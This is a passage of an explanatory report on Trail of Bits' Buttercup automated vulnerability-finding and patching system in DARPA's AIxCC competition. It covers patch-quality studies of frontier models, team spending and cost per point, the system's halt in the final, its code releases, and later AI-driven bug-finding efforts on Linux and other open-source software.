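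Results are much worse for harder vulnerabilities. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet for the password-manager company 1Password, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities from spring 2026 that needed complex fixes, including ones in Linux and Chrome. The researchers requested 6,480 patches, varying the instructions and sometimes giving wrong information about the cause. According to the updated results in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26% of the patches fixed the vulnerability cleanly, 20% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour, and 54% left it open, added a new one, or did both.

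The share of clean fixes was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, so a mistaken root-cause analysis can make a clean fix much less likely. Having seen a project's code in training also seems far from enough to produce clean fixes, since these models had presumably seen plenty of Linux. The percentages are uncertain because the two models did most of the grading, and six deliberately difficult bugs can't represent vulnerabilities in general.

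Shen and colleagues tested Buttercup with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Their benchmark has 213 tasks in C and C++, all with the root cause outside the functions in the crash's stack trace. They altered the code so that fixes the model remembered wouldn't work, and tested each patch on many additional crashing and harmless inputs. Buttercup stopped the original crash in 72.3% of tasks but passed the full checks in only 42.7%. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, passed them in 59.2% with the same model. Theori's system passed them in 29.6%.

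Each task supplied only one PoV, so testing patches against many PoVs, as Buttercup does, probably couldn't help. But its fixed sequence of agents gave it no advantage over an agent that plans its own work. Brown has said that newer reasoning models try to break a problem down before solving it, which is much of what Buttercup's workflow did for older models.

The most favourable recent figure comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, which patches software for selected partners. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that 0.53% of Defense Factory's fixes were later rolled back. It rates those patches as equal to an expert's, and patches by publicly available models one level lower. Fixes are rolled back only when somebody notices a problem, so the true error rate could be higher. A patch that stops the reported crash but leaves the flaw in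 place, like the one in mruby, might go unnoticed for a long time.

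## What Buttercup cost, where it failed and how it was released

In the final, each team had $85,000 to spend on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 for LLM queries. Buttercup used $39,600 of this $135,000, less than a third. But it largely stopped scoring after the third of seven phases, so efficient design alone doesn't explain the low spending.

### The rebuild

The first version of Buttercup took three months to develop, and Trail of Bits says the team often had to redo parts of it because of new rules from DARPA. In the semifinal it ran on a fixed allocation of virtual machines. For the final, each team received its own Azure subscription and decided how many machines to rent and what to run on them.

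Trail of Bits says it started again almost from scratch because the new analysis components were more complex, the team wanted to change the size and cost of a deployment easily between rounds, and the system had to handle errors without stopping.

Buttercup 2.0 ran in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Trail of Bits' setup instructions for the finals system use Kubernetes, a tool that starts and restarts containers across a group of machines. Kubernetes makes it easy to add fuzzing capacity by starting more copies of the same fuzzer bot. Brown told OpenSSF that the competition version ran across several Azure machines with many replicated containers. Trail of Bits described Buttercup's scale as similar to that of Lacrosse, which used 300 to 500 fuzzing agents.

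### Spending in the final

The table shows what the three prize winners spent, according to Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues report the same spending.

| Team | LLM queries | Compute | Total | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 | $73,900 | $103,300 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 | $18,500 | $39,600 | $181 |
| Theori | $11,500 | $20,300 | $31,800 | $151 |

Buttercup cost less per point than the winner's system but more than Theori's. The other four teams spent between $379 and $751 per point. Trail of Bits calls its cost per point remarkably efficient and argues that this makes Buttercup suitable for open-source projects with little money.

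Smaller efforts tend to have a lower average cost per point, because a system usually finds the easy bugs first. Team Atlanta scored 173 points more than Buttercup and spent $63,700 more, so its extra points cost about $367 each. The extra spending was still worthwhile in the competition, because saving money earned no points. These figures exclude the engineers' wages. Each finalist received $2 million to prepare, which was partly meant to cover those wages.

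Buttercup was the only finalist to spend more on LLMs than on compute, although its designers had meant to use LLMs only where conventional tools fell short. It made over 100,000 LLM requests, which cost an average of no more than 21 cents each.

Zhang and colleagues note that ranking the teams by LLM spending almost reproduces the final ranking, with only Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain out of order. Reliability could have raised both spending and scores, because a system that keeps running also keeps making requests, so the match doesn't show that spending more on LLMs wins points. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest PoV score despite spending only $1,100 on LLMs.

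### Which models did the work

Trail of Bits says Buttercup used only non-reasoning LLMs. Customers who use a reasoning model also pay for the intermediate text it writes before answering. Buttercup's designers expected little benefit from reasoning models because they had already divided the work into small steps.

Nobody has tested whether reasoning models would have scored higher in the final. Using non-reasoning models was reasonable at the time, but it is harder to justify now that models are much better at planning their own work.

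It's less clear which model did which job. GPT-4.1 was the patcher's preferred model, but only $600 of the LLM spending went to OpenAI, compared with $20,600 to Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 did most of the patching cheaply and Claude wrote most of the fuzzing inputs.

Zhang and colleagues' patching experiment suggests that $600 could have been enough. Three runs on each of the 63 planted vulnerabilities cost $120 in LLM queries with Claude Code and $222 with MultiRetrieval, or less than $4 per vulnerability. Buttercup's $600 OpenAI bill comes to $25 for each of its 24 counted patches. The input generator had far more work, since it searched for bugs whether or not a challenge contained any.

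But the patcher could also use Claude, so some of Anthropic's share may have paid for patches. If most of it went to the input generator, Buttercup spent most of its LLM budget on finding bugs and very little on patching, the part of the project that Brown considers its biggest success.

### Three practice rounds

Before the final, the organisers held three unscored rounds so that teams could test their systems at scale. Trail of Bits says the first two rounds each had a limit of $20,000 for compute and $10,000 for LLM queries.

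The first round opened on 1 April 2025 with two delta scans and 48 hours for each. According to the team's slides, Buttercup performed best of all the systems. It found and patched a vulnerability in each challenge, made no inaccurate submissions, and spent about $1,000.

The second round, in May, had 18 challenges, with up to four open at once. Buttercup stopped after processing three of them because of a problem with filename length in its vulnerability-discovery component. Linux file systems typically limit a filename to 255 bytes, so a program that builds filenames from the names of projects and harnesses, for example, can run for days before one combination is too long. The bug was so damaging because it also stopped work on the other 15 challenges.

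Trail of Bits later reran the round, and Buttercup succeeded on every challenge. The setup instructions for the finals system include a script that simulates this round, so the team could test later versions on the same workload. In the third round, in June, Buttercup found or patched vulnerabilities in 20 of 26 challenges.

These results gave the team some reason for confidence. But rerunning old challenges mainly tests for failures that have already happened, and one project in the final had unusual storage requirements.

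### The halt in the final

Buttercup was competitive in the early phases of the final, but its score levelled off after the third phase, and Theori's did after the fourth. The rules prohibited human interaction, so neither team could restart its system.

Zhang and colleagues think a Wireshark challenge in the third phase most likely triggered both. Wireshark has 47 harnesses, and each compiled to about 20.9 GB, or nearly 1 TB in total. A system that doesn't manage its storage carefully can fill its disks and crash, or lose the space it needs for other challenges.

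This is a hypothesis. Teams chose which telemetry to send to the organisers, and the records don't show exactly what went wrong inside Buttercup. Theori's system was still making LLM requests about challenges from the first phase during the third, so it may not have been cleaning up finished work. Zhang and colleagues mention no such clue for Buttercup. Neither Trail of Bits' results post nor its conference slides mention a halt, but both date from August 2025, before DARPA had released all the data.

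The timing was unlucky because the 21 planted vulnerabilities in Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd came up in the third phase or later. Most were among the C bugs that the organisers had deliberately made easy to find, so Buttercup should have done well on them.

Without the halt, Buttercup would probably have scored much higher but still not have won. It earned about 7.8 points for each vulnerability it found, so at that rate it would have needed about 22 more to catch Team Atlanta. That would have brought its total to 50 vulnerabilities, and Team Atlanta had only 43 correct PoVs.

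The halt almost certainly lowered the bill as well. If Buttercup spent all its LLM money in the first three phases, it would have spent about $49,000 over seven phases at the same rate, almost the entire LLM budget. This is an extreme case, since some requests may have continued after the scoring stopped and the phases differed in difficulty. Compute costs may have fallen less, because Azure charges for rented machines even when they are idle or doing nothing useful.

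Stalling could have raised or lowered Buttercup's cost per point. Easy C bugs would have supplied cheap points, while Wireshark was expensive to build and store. A breakdown of spending by phase would help settle the question, but nobody has published one. Still, the two prize winners with the lowest cost per point were the two that stalled, so $181 per point is a poor guide to what a complete run would have cost.

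### Could a simpler system have done as well?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a CRS that used only parallel fuzzing and simple patching agents, but ran them reliably, would have finished in the top three. Parallel fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities in their experiments, and simple patching agents correctly fixed about half.

A rough calculation supports them. If the simple system had found those 34 vulnerabilities and earned as much for each PoV, patch and bundle as Buttercup did on average, it would have needed working patches for about 17 of them, or half, to overtake Theori.

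But nobody has run such a system under the conditions of the final. The experimenters fuzzed only harnesses they knew led to a vulnerability, and they gave the patching agents the organisers' own PoVs. A real CRS would have had to divide its effort among many harnesses, group its own crashes and handle the Wireshark build. Five of the seven finalists had serious technical problems, so even basic techniques were clearly difficult to run reliably. Lacrosse, for example, never recovered after its main scheduling machine ran out of memory.

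Zhang and colleagues found that many challenges in the first two phases required LLM-based reasoning and could not be solved with basic techniques. Buttercup scored most of its points early, so its combination of LLMs and fuzzers still seems to have helped it with the harder challenges. It then missed many of the easier ones because it stopped working. More testing with very large projects would probably have helped Buttercup more than another bug-finding technique.

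### Three versions of the code

DARPA required every team to publish the code it entered in the semifinal and the final. Trail of Bits released both versions of Buttercup in August 2025 but doesn't maintain them. They were written to communicate with competition servers that have since shut down, and Trail of Bits warns that the finals version isn't very user-friendly.

The firm also released a third, standalone version, which the team prepared in the month after its final submission. Trail of Bits says it needs 8 processor cores, 16 GB of memory, 100 GB of free disk space and a network connection. It works best on Linux with an Intel or AMD processor and partly supports ARM machines such as recent Macs. Users can limit LLM spending. In a demonstration that takes less than ten minutes, Buttercup finds and patches a vulnerability planted in a sample project.

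This version runs on a laptop but uses LLMs hosted elsewhere, so users need an account with at least one provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Buttercup sends pieces of the source code to that provider, which matters little for open-source projects but could put off companies with private code, whom Brown also hopes to attract. The minimum disk space would hold no more than about a tenth of the Wireshark build. Brown says the team kept the system scalable, so an organisation with larger projects can run it on more machines.

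Zhang and colleagues see cost as a barrier to using the finalists' systems outside the competition, where budgets ran to hundreds of dollars per challenge. They call for versions that work well on one machine at minimal cost. The standalone Buttercup is an attempt at this. It can run on a laptop, but finding new bugs there is harder. Google's OSS-Fuzz already fuzzes many of the projects that come in the format Buttercup needs, so a short campaign on a small machine may have few easy bugs left to find.

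### Upkeep and later use

About a month after Buttercup's release, Brown told OpenSSF that Trail of Bits would keep a "pretty significant portion" of its $3 million prize to maintain the system. By then, the firm had made quite a few updates and accepted some tiny contributions from outsiders. DARPA and ARPA-H, a US government health research agency that co-sponsored the competition, also offered each team $200,000 to integrate its CRS into critical software.

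Trail of Bits' GitHub page shows an update to Buttercup on 16 February 2026, six months after the release. By then 1,484 people had starred (bookmarked) the project, up from about 1,250 when Brown spoke to OpenSSF, though stars measure interest more than use.

There is little public evidence that Buttercup is used in practice. Trail of Bits' project page includes the competition, talks and press, but lists no outside deployments and no real vulnerabilities found since the release. Some users may well run Buttercup privately, and maintainers often keep security reports confidential until they have a fix. The clearest public uses are in research, where other groups have tested its patcher and separated out its seed generator.

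### How the firm finds bugs now

Trail of Bits' more recent work on open-source security uses newer models and puts people back into the process. In June 2026 it began a project with OpenAI in which its engineers use AI to look for bugs in widely used software and fix them with the maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week. The engineers submitted 64 sets of changes, and maintainers had already accepted 37. Some of the changes added tests or features, so not all were vulnerability fixes.

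The announcement doesn't mention Buttercup. The engineers worked with OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. In one case, they asked the model to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library. It built a fuzzing setup instead of reading through the source code, and in under a day it produced sanitizer builds, a seed corpus and harnesses for a dozen entry points. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its fuzzing experts would have needed two to three weeks.

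Buttercup can't do this, because it needs somebody to supply the harnesses. But like Buttercup, the model used a fuzzer to find the bugs, with the LLM now making decisions that Brown's team had built into Buttercup's code. It is a little unclear how much the model decided for itself. Trail of Bits says the model had no instructions on how to proceed, while OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes repeated runs in which engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts.

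Trail of Bits now considers finding bugs easier than confirming them, judging their severity, writing patches that maintainers will accept and coordinating disclosure. Without guidance, the models tended to rate every bug as critical. AIxCC tested confirmation and patching but awarded no points for judging severity or persuading a maintainer to accept a change.

### Comparing the cost per flaw

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a much larger automated effort aimed at the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI reports that in one run its pipeline validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them, at an API cost of $1.2 million. All were local privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI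 Research*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw and says that the agents, using an unreleased model, built working exploits for them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed.

OpenAI's figure covers only API charges, so the closer comparison is with Buttercup's LLM bill, which was about $750 for each of the 28 vulnerabilities it found. By that measure, Buttercup, the older system, would look cheaper. Its total bill, about $1,410 per vulnerability, is similar to OpenAI's figure.

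Buttercup also had a much easier task than OpenAI's pipeline. It mostly found planted bugs, many of them deliberately easy, using harnesses the organisers supplied, and it only had to trigger a fault. OpenAI's pipeline looked for real flaws in some of the world's most closely studied code and had to show that an attacker could use them to take over a machine. A similar price per flaw would therefore be a large improvement.

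The patches are harder to compare. Buttercup cost about $2,080 for each of its 19 successful patches, which had to pass the project's tests and withstand every team's PoVs. OpenAI's pipeline generated patches for 948 flaws, but that figure doesn't show how many patches kernel developers accepted. OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly to fix the flaws, but the $1.2 million doesn't include the time they spend checking and revising the patches.
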